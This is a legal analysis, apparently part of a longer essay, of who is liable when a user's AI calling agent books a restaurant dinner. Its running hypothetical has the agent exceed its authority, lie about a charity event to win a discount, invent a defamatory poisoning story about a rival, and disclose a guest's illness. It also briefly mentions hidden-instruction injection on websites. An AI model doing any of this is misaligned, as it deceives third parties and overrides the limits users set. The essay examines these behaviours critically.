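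The kind of illness also matters. A guest with coeliac disease, who can't eat gluten, would probably want the kitchen to know, and a sensible human assistant would mention it but not another guest's depression. Even for the coeliac guest, the AI agent could have said that one person needed a gluten-free meal and left out the diagnosis. The user's "yes" doesn't settle what the agent should disclose, because the secret belonged to the guest.

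### Telling the host that the caller is an AI

The AI agent may also mislead the host by not disclosing that it is software. Since 2 August 2026, article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that they inform people they are AI, unless it is obvious. In 2025, the European Commission proposed giving existing systems more time to mark synthetic content, as part of a wider delay to parts of the Act, but it did not propose delaying this duty.

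The duty falls on the provider. Article 50 separately requires "deployers", the Act's term for those who use an AI system, to disclose deepfakes, which could include a call in a clone of a real person's voice. But someone who uses the system for a personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer, so the diner has no duty under article 50. A company that had its AI agent ring suppliers in the managing director's cloned voice probably would have one.

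The American rules are older and leave the user more exposed. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial" voice, and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that this includes AI-generated voices. The caller generally needs prior consent to use such a voice in calls to a mobile phone or a home line. That requirement doesn't cover a restaurant's landline, and a restaurant that advertises a mobile number for bookings has arguably consented. FCC rules also require an artificial-voice message to begin by naming whoever is responsible for the call. The host therefore learns the user's name, but not that she is talking to a machine. In 2024 the FCC proposed requiring AI callers to disclose that as well.

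Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a person who makes an unlawful call can owe $500 for it. In a 2015 ruling on apps that sent text messages for their users, the FCC treated users as the callers when they picked the recipient and pressed send, but held the app's maker responsible when the app automatically messaged a user's whole address book. A user's "yes" to an agent's "I'll call the restaurant" looks a lot like pressing send. This may be the one point on which a one-word approval largely decides who is liable. However, the ruling is older than AI agents, and the Supreme Court decided in 2025 that trial courts needn't follow the FCC's reading of the Act.

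State disclosure rules are mostly written for cases where a business uses AI and a consumer may be fooled. Utah requires a business to disclose that it is using generative AI if a consumer clearly asks. California forbids using a bot online to mislead people into thinking it is human in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Neither rule fits a diner's AI agent that phones a restaurant.

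| What the agent says | Fault required | Effect of the user's yes |
|---|---|---|
| A promise, such as the €500 deposit | None | Binds the user if it covered terms of that kind |
| A false claim, when the restaurant cancels | None, if the claim mattered to the deal | Doesn't save the booking |
| A false claim, when the restaurant wants damages | Dishonesty for fraud, otherwise usually carelessness; in England the user may have to prove reasonable belief | Not fraud by itself; careless mainly if the user had been warned |
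| An accusation against a rival | In the US, at least carelessness if the rival is a private figure; in England, knowing involvement in the words | Shows that the user started the call, not that they knew what the agent would say |
| A guest's private information | Varies by country; private users are often exempt from the GDPR | Can't replace the guest's consent |
| Nothing about being an AI | Usually none | No duty for a private user under article 50; in the US it may make the user the caller |

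## What the other party knew and what the user did afterwards

The user approved the restaurant call before anyone had mentioned a minimum spend. What the host knew when she named the minimum, and what the user did after learning of it, can matter more than the user's "yes". If the restaurant can see that the AI agent is making a mistake, it may be unable to hold the user to the result. But a user who never authorised a deal can still become bound by going along with it.

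### Terms the restaurant should have doubted

Under article 7 of the UN's Model Law on Automated Contracting, an AI agent's acceptance counts as the user's even if the outcome was unexpected. But under article 8, the restaurant can't rely on the acceptance if the user "could not reasonably have expected the action" and the restaurant "knew or could reasonably be expected to have known" that the user didn't expect it. The parties can agree on a different rule.

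The user has to meet both conditions, and probably wouldn't in the case of the €2,000 minimum. Someone booking for 20 could reasonably expect a minimum spend, and the host had no reason to think this user didn't. But suppose the host says that the minimum is €2,000 for the whole party, and the AI agent replies, "€2,000 a head is fine." No diner would expect to owe €40,000, and the host knows she never asked for it. Article 8 would stop the restaurant from claiming that amount.

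According to UNCITRAL's guide, the first condition depends on what the user could reasonably have expected, not on what they actually expected. The purpose of the contract, the type of transaction and the customs of the trade all matter. Information about how the system works may also matter, although users may not understand it. The second condition covers both a host who knew and one who ought to have known.

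The guide contains no worked cases, but it lists the kinds of trouble that the article covers: unexpected output from a system running exactly as designed, errors in programming or transmission, and interference by a third party. A user who meets the conditions could deny that there is a contract at all, or deny only that it includes a particular term, which would suit a diner who still wants the table.

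Article 8 is optional, so the Model Law prints it in square brackets. Some participants in the drafting thought a special rule was unnecessary and might interfere with each country's existing law of mistake. If a state adopted article 7 without article 8, a user faced with a €40,000 dinner would have to rely on ordinary contract law.

### Trades at 250 times the market rate

The closest rule in ordinary contract law is unilateral mistake, which applies when one party is wrong about a term and the other knows it. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal applied this rule to contracts that two programs had made. The judges believed no court had done so before.

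Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. It also placed most of the standing offers to buy and sell there, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. B2C2, a trading company, traded there using software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost entirely himself. The software normally set its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. In case there were too few orders, Boonen had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

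On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its pricing program, which stopped placing orders. By 19 April, hardly any orders were left. The exchange's software wrongly classed two customers who had borrowed ether as unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was now B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, instead of the roughly 12 bitcoin it would have received at the market rate.

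Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued, relying on a term that made completed orders irreversible. Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the two customers had been mistaken about the price.

The court had to decide whose knowledge counted, since no human at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened. Four of the five judges looked to the knowledge of the programmer, Boonen. They asked whether he knew, or had reason to know, when he wrote the software that only a mistaken person would accept his fallback price, and whether he meant to profit from that. They accepted that he had mainly wanted to keep the software running when data was missing and had thought a sale at that price unlikely, and B2C2 won its contract claim.

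The majority also held that the customers had made the wrong kind of mistake, because their assumption that the exchange would work properly was about the circumstances of the contract and not its terms. The judges took this distinction from *Smith v Hughes* (1871), an English case about a racehorse trainer who wanted old oats and bought new ones. A seller who knows that the buyer is wrong about the age of the oats can still enforce the sale, unless he also knows that the buyer thinks the contract promises old oats.

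Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. The answer was obvious, because Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". The majority thought his test was artificial because the traders had chosen a system in which nobody reviewed a deal before it became final.

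Mance's approach seems fairer in a case this extreme. The majority's approach provides more certainty, which matters on an exchange where programs make thousands of trades and a seller may already have spent the proceeds. Certainty matters less to a restaurant that takes a few bookings a day.

### When no programmer chose the terms

The majority's test worked because both programs were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. Boonen had typed in the price of 10 bitcoin, so it made sense to ask him why. In the restaurant case, nobody at the provider typed in a €2,000 minimum, and its engineers have never heard of the restaurant. Cheong and Zou (2025) argue in *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting* that looking to the programmer becomes increasingly hard to justify when a system learns and produces results its makers didn't foresee. The trial judge in *Quoine*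 also expected that the law would need to develop for artificial intelligence.

This is less of a problem on the restaurant call. In *Quoine*, the court had to find out what the party that gained from the mistake had known. On the call, that party is the restaurant, and its host is a person who can be asked what she thought when she heard "€2,000 a head".

The problem returns if the restaurant uses an AI agent too. Suppose the restaurant's agent misreads a price list and names a minimum of €20,000, and the user's agent accepts. No programmer on either side imagined this deal, so nobody had the knowledge that the majority's test requires. The law of mistake therefore wouldn't release the user under that test. It could under Mance's, because anyone who read the transcript would see the error.

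The majority allowed for people who learn of a problem after the programming is finished. If a restaurant owner notices that AI callers accept any minimum and leaves the booking software running to profit from them, a court could find that the owner had the knowledge Boonen lacked.

The distinction between terms and circumstances also makes the user's case harder, because a belief that one's AI agent will stick to normal prices is a belief about how software will behave, much like the customers' belief that the exchange wouldn't fail. The user's best answer is that the programs in *Quoine* priced the trades just as their designers intended, which nobody would say of an agent that offers 20 times the price it heard.

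Cheong and Zou describe two suggestions from other scholars. Harsimar Dhanoa would look at what the contracting party knew rather than what the programmer knew, because that party chose the software. Vincent Ooi would make whoever deploys the software bear the risk of its failures, unless it would be unreasonable for the other side to exploit an obvious mistake. Ooi's rule is close to article 8 and suits the restaurant call well. It would hold the user to an ordinary minimum but not to an absurd one, and no one would have to guess what the programmer had been thinking.

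### A host who knows the caller is software

A host who learns that the caller is an AI agent should be slower to believe an acceptance that no sensible person would give. A human caller who says "€2,000 a head is fine" might conceivably be joking or very rich, but the same words from an AI agent are much more likely to be an error. The host can check by asking for the user's phone number. She still can't infer which terms the user would reject just from knowing that the caller is an AI agent. If she could, no restaurant could safely take a booking from one.

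A host who causes the error is in a worse position. If she falsely tells the AI agent, "Your customer has just texted me to say that €5,000 is fine," and the agent believes her, the user could cancel the deal for misrepresentation. If the restaurant instead hides an instruction on its website telling AI agents to accept the most expensive menu, it may not have stated anything false. Article 8 would still help the user, because the restaurant can hardly deny knowing that the user didn't expect the result. UNCITRAL's guide mentions only interference by third parties, but the article's wording is broad enough to cover interference by the restaurant itself.

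Hard bargaining is different. A host may ask a caller about their budget, and an AI agent that reveals it has been indiscreet, as a human assistant might be. A fair test is whether the tactic would work on a competent human, as asking about the budget often would. A host who repeats "the minimum is €5,000" forty times until the software gives in is exploiting a defect, because that would not work on a competent human.

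Under the doctrine of unconscionability, courts can also set aside a bargain that a stronger party obtained by taking advantage of a weaker one. In Singapore, the weaker party must have had a physical, mental or emotional infirmity or something similar, while Australian courts look for a "special disadvantage" that was evident to the stronger party.

Cheong and Zou propose adapting this doctrine to AI. Courts would ask whether a business ought to have known that its system would leave customers as a group unable to protect their interests, instead of whether it knew that a particular customer was vulnerable. Australian consumer law already allows something similar, because a "system of conduct" can be unconscionable even if nobody identifies a victim. In 2024, Australia's High Court applied this to a college that had removed two enrolment checks to increase its profits, knowing that the checks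 protected students from unsuitable courses and the resulting debts.

The second model that Cheong and Zou recommend comes from the United States, where courts weigh an unfair bargaining process and unfair terms on a sliding scale. The worse the terms, the less the customer has to prove about the process. In one Californian case, a lender charged 200% interest on a $99,000 loan, about ten times the standard rate. The court thought this so severe that the borrower needed to show only slight unfairness in the bargaining.

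These proposals mainly protect people who face a company's AI system, but here the diner brought the AI agent to the conversation. The proposals fit better if the restaurant has a script for charging AI callers more. They may fit the provider best, since a company that removed a price check because the check reduced completed bookings would have acted much like the Australian college. But Cheong and Zou also agree that people who choose to use opaque technology should bear its risks. That would count against a business whose AI agent calls suppliers every day, and perhaps slightly against the diner.

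### Mistakes that a person can take back

Section 10 of UETA lets people undo certain mistakes they make when dealing with somebody else's electronic agent. Suppose a woman orders from a shop's automated website and types 1,000 when she means 100. She can cancel the order if the website gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, for example on a confirmation screen. To do so, she must tell the shop promptly when she learns of the error and say that she didn't intend to be bound. She must also take reasonable steps to return the goods, or destroy them if the shop prefers, and she must not have used them or benefited from them. Neither the original act nor the version published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes lets the parties contract out of these rules.

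The section covers a person's error but not an AI agent's, which the drafters' comment calls a "system error". If the two sides had agreed on a security procedure and only one followed it, that party may be able to avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. Otherwise the general law of mistake applies. A diner and a restaurant are unlikely to have agreed on such a procedure.

Even a user who makes the error themselves gets little help. If the user types "200 guests" and the AI agent books for 200, the user made the mistake while dealing with their own agent, not the restaurant's.

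Section 10 may protect the host instead. If she says "€200" when she means "€2,000", and the AI agent accepts without reading the figure back, she has made an error in dealing with another person's electronic agent. She could withdraw by ringing the user promptly, as long as a court treats the call as an electronic record. A provider that doesn't want its bookings undone therefore has a reason to make its agent repeat the terms before accepting them.

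### Accepting the deal afterwards

Even if a court finds that the AI agent had no authority to accept the minimum spend, the user can still become bound through ratification, which the Restatement defines as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". Once the user ratifies the acceptance, the law treats the agent as having had authority all along.

A principal has to know what they are ratifying. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification* requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" by the principal, made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". Under the California Civil Code's *Section 2314*, a principal who ratified with imperfect knowledge of the material facts can take the ratification back. Page's older treatise *The Law Of Contracts* makes a possible exception for people who have relied on the ratification in good faith.

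A principal can ratify without saying "yes". DeMott explains in *Ratification* that silence alone is not consent, even if the principal knows all the facts. But silence can amount to consent if the two sides have dealt with each other before and the principal knows that the other will take it that way. If a user's AI agent has booked at the same restaurant five times and the user has always paid without comment, the user should expect the host to treat silence about a sixth booking as agreement.

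Keeping the benefit of a deal can also show consent, but not if there is another explanation for keeping it. DeMott discusses a Colorado case from 2008 in which a lawyer settled his client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund for victims of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that taking this money ratified the settlement, but the court wouldn't accept that without further investigation of the facts.

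A principal must take the whole deal or none of it. *The Law Of Contracts*, in its section *Ratification*, describes a partner who sold the firm's goods and let the buyer deduct a debt that the partner personally owed. The firm couldn't approve the sale and also demand the deducted amount. DeMott points out that it would be equally unfair to let a principal keep a deal while disowning the means the agent used to get it. So if the false charity claim won the group 15% off, a user who learns of the lie can't keep the discount and blame the software for it. But the poisoning story did nothing to secure the table, so going ahead with the dinner doesn't endorse it.

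The restaurant needs some protection while the user decides, because the user could otherwise spend a week looking for a cheaper place and ratify only if the search failed. Under a set of international contract principles, summarised in Unilex's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues*, the other party can set a reasonable deadline for ratification. If it neither knew nor had reason to know that the agent lacked authority, it can also withdraw before the principal ratifies.

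A person may not be able to ratify what software did. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* describes a lawsuit over an unlawful text-message advertisement. The court held that the defendants couldn't have ratified the message because the firm that sent it was not their agent. An AI agent isn't a legal agent either, though it does at least say it is calling for the user. A court could often avoid this question, because a user who reads the terms and then tells the restaurant "see you on the 14th" has personally agreed to them, whatever the software's legal status.

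### Objecting within an hour, or holding the dinner

Suppose a summary reaches the user's phone five minutes after the call ends, and it lists the €2,000 minimum and the €500 deposit.

In the first timeline, the user reads it at half past three and rings the restaurant straight away to say they never agreed to those terms. This rules out ratification, because the user has rejected the deal and received nothing from it. The restaurant is also unlikely to have turned away another large party in half an hour, so it would struggle to show that it relied on the booking.

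But a prompt objection doesn't cancel authority the AI agent already had. If "arrange dinner for 20" covered an ordinary deposit and minimum, the contract existed at three o'clock, and the user's call is only a cancellation. The restaurant could keep the €500, though many would return it to a customer who called so soon. If the agent had no authority over the minimum, there is no booking, but the user can ask the host for better terms, which she can refuse. Something like this may have happened in Davos, where Heyneman eventually paid a smaller sum. Paying less under a new arrangement doesn't ratify the original one.

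On the second timeline, the user ignores the summary and holds the dinner on 14 March. The guests eat and drink €1,200 worth, and the restaurant asks for €2,000. The user owes the €1,200 either way, so the dispute is about the other €800. A user who had read the summary and gone ahead would almost certainly owe that too, but one who never opened it will say that they ratified nothing, because they didn't know about the minimum.

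The Arkansas Supreme Court's decision in *Martin v. Hickman* (1897) supports that user. An agent exceeded his authority in buying some property, and the principal received it and sold it before learning what the agent had done. The court held that this wasn't ratification, because when the principal found out, it was too late to undo the purchase. A diner who first hears of the minimum when the bill arrives can't return the dinner either, but the facts had been on the diner's phone for days.

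### Whether an unread summary counts as knowledge

Taken literally, the Ninth Circuit's instruction favours the user, because nobody can have "full and complete knowledge" of a message they haven't opened. But if that were the whole rule, users would do best never to read their summaries, because they could keep the good deals and say they didn't know about the bad ones.

The Singapore Court of Appeal treats people who deliberately ignore the obvious as if they actually knew it. American courts can likewise find ratification when a principal knew enough that a reasonable person would have investigated, but went ahead without doing so. A user who sees "Booked, but please check the minimum spend" and swipes it away probably knew enough to investigate and chose not to. But a user who sees only "You're booked for 14 March!" has little reason to suspect anything, even if the terms are one tap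 away.

The restaurant may have an easier argument in estoppel. For example, the user might ring to change the number of guests from 20 to 18 without mentioning the minimum. The host would reasonably take the call as confirming the rest of the deal. If she then turned away another group, the user might be unable to deny having ratified the deal.

Another rule from the American Law Institute covers principals whose existence the other party doesn't know about. Such a principal can be liable if they have "notice" of what their agent did and don't take reasonable steps to correct the other party's belief. This could apply if the host thought she was speaking directly to the customer. Notice is easier to prove than knowledge because it includes facts a person had reason to know, so an unread summary is much better evidence of notice than of ratification. The restaurant must also show that it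 changed its position because of the booking.

All of this assumes the summary is accurate. If the AI agent leaves out the minimum spend, a user who reads every word still doesn't know about it, so holding the dinner doesn't count as ratification. The restaurant can avoid the dispute by texting the user its terms before the dinner and asking for a reply. A user who answers "yes" has approved a finished text that includes the price.

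## Whether terms of service or signed instructions can settle the question in advance

Diners and restaurants could avoid many of these disputes by agreeing beforehand who is responsible for what an AI agent says. In November 2026, OpenAI and several American banks put such rules into their customer contracts. Engineers are also working on a way for an AI agent to carry a signed statement of its limits that the other side can check.

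### What users have agreed to

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, include a section on dots and similar features that makes users "responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf". This covers much more than purchases. If a dot had made the restaurant call, accepting the minimum spend would be an action, and the charity claim, the guest's illness and the poisoning story would all be content.

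Users must also provide "oversight appropriate to the task", which includes setting limits and "reviewing actions and communications". Requiring review is reasonable for an email, but for a live call the user can only set limits beforehand and read the transcript afterwards. If a purchase goes wrong, the user must promptly report the error to the bank or payment company.

A different section, on outside apps that people connect to ChatGPT, says the user is "solely responsible" for the actions they take, and gives the example of requesting a reservation on a restaurant's website. The section on dots omits "solely", which gives users a little more room to argue that the provider shares the responsibility. Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI agrees to cover some business customers if its models' output infringes somebody's intellectual property. So a provider can accept the risk of what its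 software produces to win business, but the section on dots contains no similar promise about defamation or bad bargains.

Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* (2026) makes the customer solely responsible for any instruction from an AI agent acting for them. The bank treats the instruction as authorised even if it "exceed[s] or otherwise conflict[s] with" what the customer told the agent. This deemed-authorised clause is harsher than OpenAI's wording. Someone who has accepted responsibility for an agent's actions can still object that a particular payment went beyond what they allowed, but Citibank's customer has agreed in advance that this makes no difference. The bank's general online agreement has a similar warning, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026).

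Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) is milder. Requests from an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you", and the bank can block such tools. The change took effect on 24 November, and customers accepted it by continuing to use the bank's online services, even just to check a balance.

### Why the banks wrote these clauses

A month earlier, the same banks had been trying to keep AI agents out of customers' accounts. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi does not let outside agents log in to accounts or make transactions, though customers can share read-only data through some approved services. Bank of America is limiting access until it works out who is liable for payments an AI agent authorises, and it wants a human to approve any money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase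 is blocking agents while it builds its own protections. Citi's clause therefore applies mostly to customers who have ignored the bank's policy.

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that banks were worried because customers were giving AI agents their passwords and some agents seemed to be acting without instructions. Agents had also contacted call centres. Many banks couldn't tell whether the customer had directed what an agent was doing. Morgan Stanley had begun blocking agents, but a spokesperson said it had seen no "rogue AI agents" on its platforms, so it isn't clear how common the problem was.

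A bank in that position has a fair argument for the clause. It sees a correct password and an instruction to pay, but not the conversation in which the customer said "nothing over €1,500". If the customer could reverse the payment by showing it that conversation later, the bank would bear the loss from software it had told the customer not to use.

The banks also have a commercial reason to discourage AI agents. Albu cites a report in which the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, warns that agents could move idle cash into accounts that pay more interest. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay none. Paying 3% on those deposits would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. Their security concerns may still be valid, but this incentive is a reason not to take the banks' word for how much risk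 their customers should carry.

### People who never signed

The restaurant is not a party to any of these contracts. When users accept responsibility for a dot's actions, they make that promise to OpenAI, which can rely on it if a user complains or if someone sues the company over what the dot said. An outsider can usually enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give that outsider a right, and nothing in the section on dots suggests that they meant to give one to the restaurant, the sick guest or the rival restaurant.

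The restaurant might still cite the terms as evidence, arguing that because they are public, everyone who uses a dot has openly accepted responsibility for it. But a user can accept responsibility for an agent's mistakes without giving it the power to agree to anything on the user's behalf. The host would also have to show that she knew about the terms and relied on them when she took the booking, which very few hosts could do.

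The same limit applies to Citibank's clause. Suppose the AI agent uses the diner's password to send the restaurant €2,000, despite the diner's €1,500 limit. The clause may stop the diner from getting the money back from the bank, but it doesn't determine whether the restaurant was entitled to it. If the agent had no authority to accept the minimum spend, the diner can still ask the restaurant to return the money.

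A restaurant could write a clause such as "Anyone who books through an AI agent accepts everything the agent agrees to." If the host reads this out on the call and the AI agent says "fine", the clause binds the user only if the agent had authority to accept it, and that authority is what the restaurant and the user are arguing about. The clause works if the user accepted it personally, for example when opening an account with a booking website a year earlier.

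Businesses that deal with each other regularly can settle this in advance more easily. The European Law Institute, an independent organisation that drafts model rules, has a 2026 draft of terms for automated contracting between businesses. Even the final terms would bind only companies that put them in their contracts. A hotel whose AI agent orders from the same wine merchant every week could sign such terms once, but a diner calling a restaurant for the first time has no opportunity to do so.

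Contracts can sometimes protect the person on the other end of the phone. OpenAI requires businesses that create synthetic voices with its Prompt-to-Voice feature to disclose clearly that the speech is AI-generated, and to make their own users do the same. A host may therefore be told that she is talking to software even where no law requires disclosure. If the business breaks the rule, though, OpenAI can complain about the breach of contract, but the host probably can't.

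### What American payment law adds

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, protect consumers from unauthorised electronic transfers out of their accounts. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss generally owes no more than $50. Under section 1693l of the Act, a bank's contract can't take these rights away, and a consumer can waive them only when settling a dispute.

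The protection depends on how the regulation defines an unauthorised transfer. Section 1005.2(m) defines it as a transfer that someone other than the consumer initiates "without actual authority" and from which the consumer receives no benefit. But the definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer "furnished" the means of access, such as a card or password, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised.

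Under the official commentary, if a customer lends a debit card to a relative to withdraw $100 and the relative withdraws $600, the customer bears the whole loss. The bank is responsible only for withdrawals made after the customer tells it to stop accepting them. This is stricter on the customer than ordinary agency law, under which the extra $500 would be outside the relative's authority.

A user who gives an AI agent their banking password looks a lot like the customer who lent the card. The regulation's definition of a "person" covers people and organisations but not software, so a court would have to decide whether the consumer or the agent's provider initiated the transfer. The consumer loses either way. If the consumer initiated it, using the agent as a tool, the transfer isn't unauthorised. If the provider did, the consumer had furnished the provider with the password. American Banker's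 *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance*, an opinion piece, also warns that banks may not be liable for losses that a customer's authorised agent causes, which could leave consumers unprotected.

So when an agent with the customer's password spends too much, which is the most common kind of mistake, Citibank's clause adds little to existing law. The clause matters more in some less common situations, but section 1693l may stop the bank from relying on it there.

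If a customer tells the bank to stop accepting the agent's instructions, the agent's transfers from then on can count as unauthorised, regardless of the contract. A criminal might also hijack the agent, perhaps by hiding instructions on a web page. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes Regulation E, advised in 2021 that people haven't "furnished" a password if a criminal tricked them into revealing it. It is unclear whether the same applies to a customer who willingly gave the password to software that a criminal then hijacked.

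Under the clause, Citibank also has "no obligation to investigate" whether the customer gave the agent authority. But the Act requires a bank to investigate when a consumer reports an unauthorised transfer in time, and to prove in a lawsuit that the transfer was authorised. A clause can't remove either duty. Citibank partly recognises such limits by making the customer responsible for transfers made in their name only "to the fullest extent permitted by law".

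Citibank's agreement also governs domestic wire transfers, which Regulation E's ordinary protections don't cover. Under state laws on wire transfers, a bank that follows a commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith can generally treat a payment order as the customer's even if the customer never authorised it. This is probably why Citibank has customers acknowledge that its login procedure is "commercially reasonable".

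If a New Yorker's AI agent wires the €500 deposit to a restaurant in Paris, however, the payment is a remittance transfer. Federal law usually lets the sender cancel such a transfer within 30 minutes of paying, as long as the money hasn't reached the recipient. A user who reads the agent's summary straight away could cancel and get the deposit back without proving anything about the agent's authority.

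Credit card law is closer to the moderate view of the restaurant call. Under the Truth in Lending Act, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, which means use by someone who had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and from which the cardholder received no benefit. A bank that charged the diner's card for the deposit would therefore have to ask much the same questions about authority as a court applying agency law. Even if the agent had no authority, the $50 limit may not protect the diner, because a held table is a benefit.

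Lawyers expect these gaps to end in litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. Albu reports that regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions in October, and that officials thought the law might need to clarify how customers authorise autonomous systems and who is liable for their mistakes. By early December, regulators were reportedly also examining whether the banks' policies on liability for AI agents were unfair (PYMNTS, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies*, 2026).

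Under federal consumer finance law, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury. A bank would argue that customers can easily avoid the loss by keeping their passwords to themselves. That argument is good when a customer ignored a clear warning, but weaker when the customer gave the agent a firm limit and couldn't have known the agent would exceed it, especially if the bank could have asked for confirmation before sending an unusual payment.

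### Unfair terms in Europe

European law gives consumers broader protection. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against the consumer. In *Aziz* (2013), a Spanish mortgage case, the Court of Justice of the EU said that the test of good faith is whether a business dealing fairly could reasonably assume that the consumer would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations. Britain has kept similar rules in its Consumer Rights Act 2015.

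A clause like Citibank's might fail that test. A customer might well agree to be responsible for an agent that follows instructions or makes small mistakes, but few would agree that the bank never has to investigate a payment, however large, that contradicted their instructions. OpenAI's wording is vaguer, and courts must read an ambiguous standard term in the consumer's favour. A British court might therefore hold that users are responsible for the instructions they give, but not for a story about poisoned customers that the model made up. British consumers also have a right to a service performed with reasonable care and skill, and the provider can't exclude that right by making users responsible for everything.

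These rules also apply to the restaurant's terms if the diner is a consumer. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that irrevocably bind consumers who had no real opportunity to learn of them before making the contract. The diner never heard the terms, but the restaurant can reply that it told the diner's AI agent, and a court might well accept that.

Another entry covers businesses that keep a customer's money when the customer cancels but offer nothing equivalent when the business cancels. The €500 deposit could fail on that ground even if the AI agent had authority to accept it. The €2,000 minimum is safer, because courts usually can't review whether a clearly stated price is fair, and a minimum spend is probably part of the price.

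Unfair-terms law gives businesses little protection. Heyneman was arranging a corporate sponsorship, so he couldn't have relied on the directive if his dispute had reached a European court.

### How a signed mandate works

Contracts of this kind allocate losses but don't show the restaurant what the user approved, which a signed mandate can do. The signature relies on two matching keys, which are very long numbers. The user's phone keeps one key secret and uses it to calculate a signature from the exact text of the mandate. Anyone with the other key, which is public, can check that the signature matches the text. If someone changes "€1,500" to "€2,500", the check fails.

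Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, a set of technical rules for purchases by AI agents, in September 2025. In that first version, a purchase with the user present would work roughly like this for the restaurant booking:

1. The user asks the AI agent for a table for 20 on 14 March, and the agent records the request in an "intent mandate".
2. The restaurant's software sends back an exact offer, with the €500 deposit and the €2,000 minimum, and signs it. The restaurant is now committed to those terms.
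3. The user sees the offer on their own device and signs it, for example with a fingerprint. This creates a "cart mandate", which records what both sides agreed to.
4. A "payment mandate" tells the bank or card company that an AI agent was involved and that the user was present.

This is approval of a finished text, including the minimum spend.

When the user will be absent, they sign the intent mandate in advance. It contains conditions such as a price limit, a list of acceptable sellers and an expiry time. Before the user signs, the AI agent restates the request as it understands it, so the user can correct any misunderstanding. If the agent later finds an offer that meets the conditions, it can complete the purchase without asking again. A seller who has doubts can require the user to return and confirm.

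The protocol covers payments, but the same idea works for other tasks. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues propose extending the systems that let people log in to one website with an account from another. The AI agent would carry three digital certificates. One identifies the user and another identifies the agent. The third links them and lists what the user allows the agent to do and for how long. A restaurant's booking software could check that the certificates are genuine, still valid, and cover what the agent is trying to agree to. South and colleagues also recommend turning limits written in ordinary language into precise permissions, because software can't reliably enforce an instruction like "don't spend too much".

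A mandate of this kind comes from the user, not the AI agent, so the restaurant can rely on it to argue that the agent had apparent authority. A user who signs a €2,500 limit because it was the default will find it very hard to dispute a €2,000 minimum, even if they signed as carelessly as most people approve prompts.

### What a signature can't prove

Wagman accepts that signed mandates are necessary but argues they aren't enough. "A signature can prove what was authorized," she writes, but it can't prove that the AI agent understood the user's preferences or acted in their interest, or that nobody was paying it to favour a particular seller. In her example of the ruined family holiday, a mandate with a $5,000 limit would have allowed every booking.

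Part of her solution is a fuller mandate that would record not only a price limit but also the user's priorities, the compromises they would accept, and when the agent must ask, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". That condition would have prevented both the family's flights and the diner's deposit. But every extra condition makes the mandate longer and less likely to be read.

Wagman also wants rules for who pays when an agent stays within its mandate but uses bad judgment. Her model is the rule that card companies adopted when they introduced chips. A shop or bank that hadn't switched to chips had to bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave it a strong reason to upgrade. A similar rule for AI agents might make the restaurant bear the excess if it ignored a limit it could have checked, and the provider bear it if the agent had no readable limit to show. She doubts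 that the companies now writing the technical standards will produce such a rule, because each would prefer that someone else bear the loss.

Showing the other side a price limit also makes a lower price harder to get. If the restaurant knows the diner will pay up to €1,500, it has little reason to offer a table for €1,200. The software could hide the limit and say only whether a given price is acceptable. But if the restaurant could ask as often as it liked, it could find a limit between €1,000 and €2,000 to within a euro in ten questions, by halving the range each time. Making the restaurant sign each price as a binding offer would help, because it could not then test a price without committing to it.

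### A mandate for the restaurant call

The diner's mandate might look like this:

| Subject | What the user signs | Effect on the call |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Book dinner for 20 on 14 March, starting between 7 and 8 p.m. | The AI agent may make a booking as well as ask about prices |
| Price | At most €1,500 in total, including any minimum spend | The €2,000 minimum is outside the limit |
| Deposit | Up to €200 if refundable; otherwise ask first | The €500 deposit needs a new approval |
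| Type of event | Private birthday dinner | Contradicts the charity claim |
| Personal details | The user's name and number; dietary needs without names or diagnoses | The agent may not mention the guest's illness |
| Expiry | 6 p.m. today | The agent can't try again next week |

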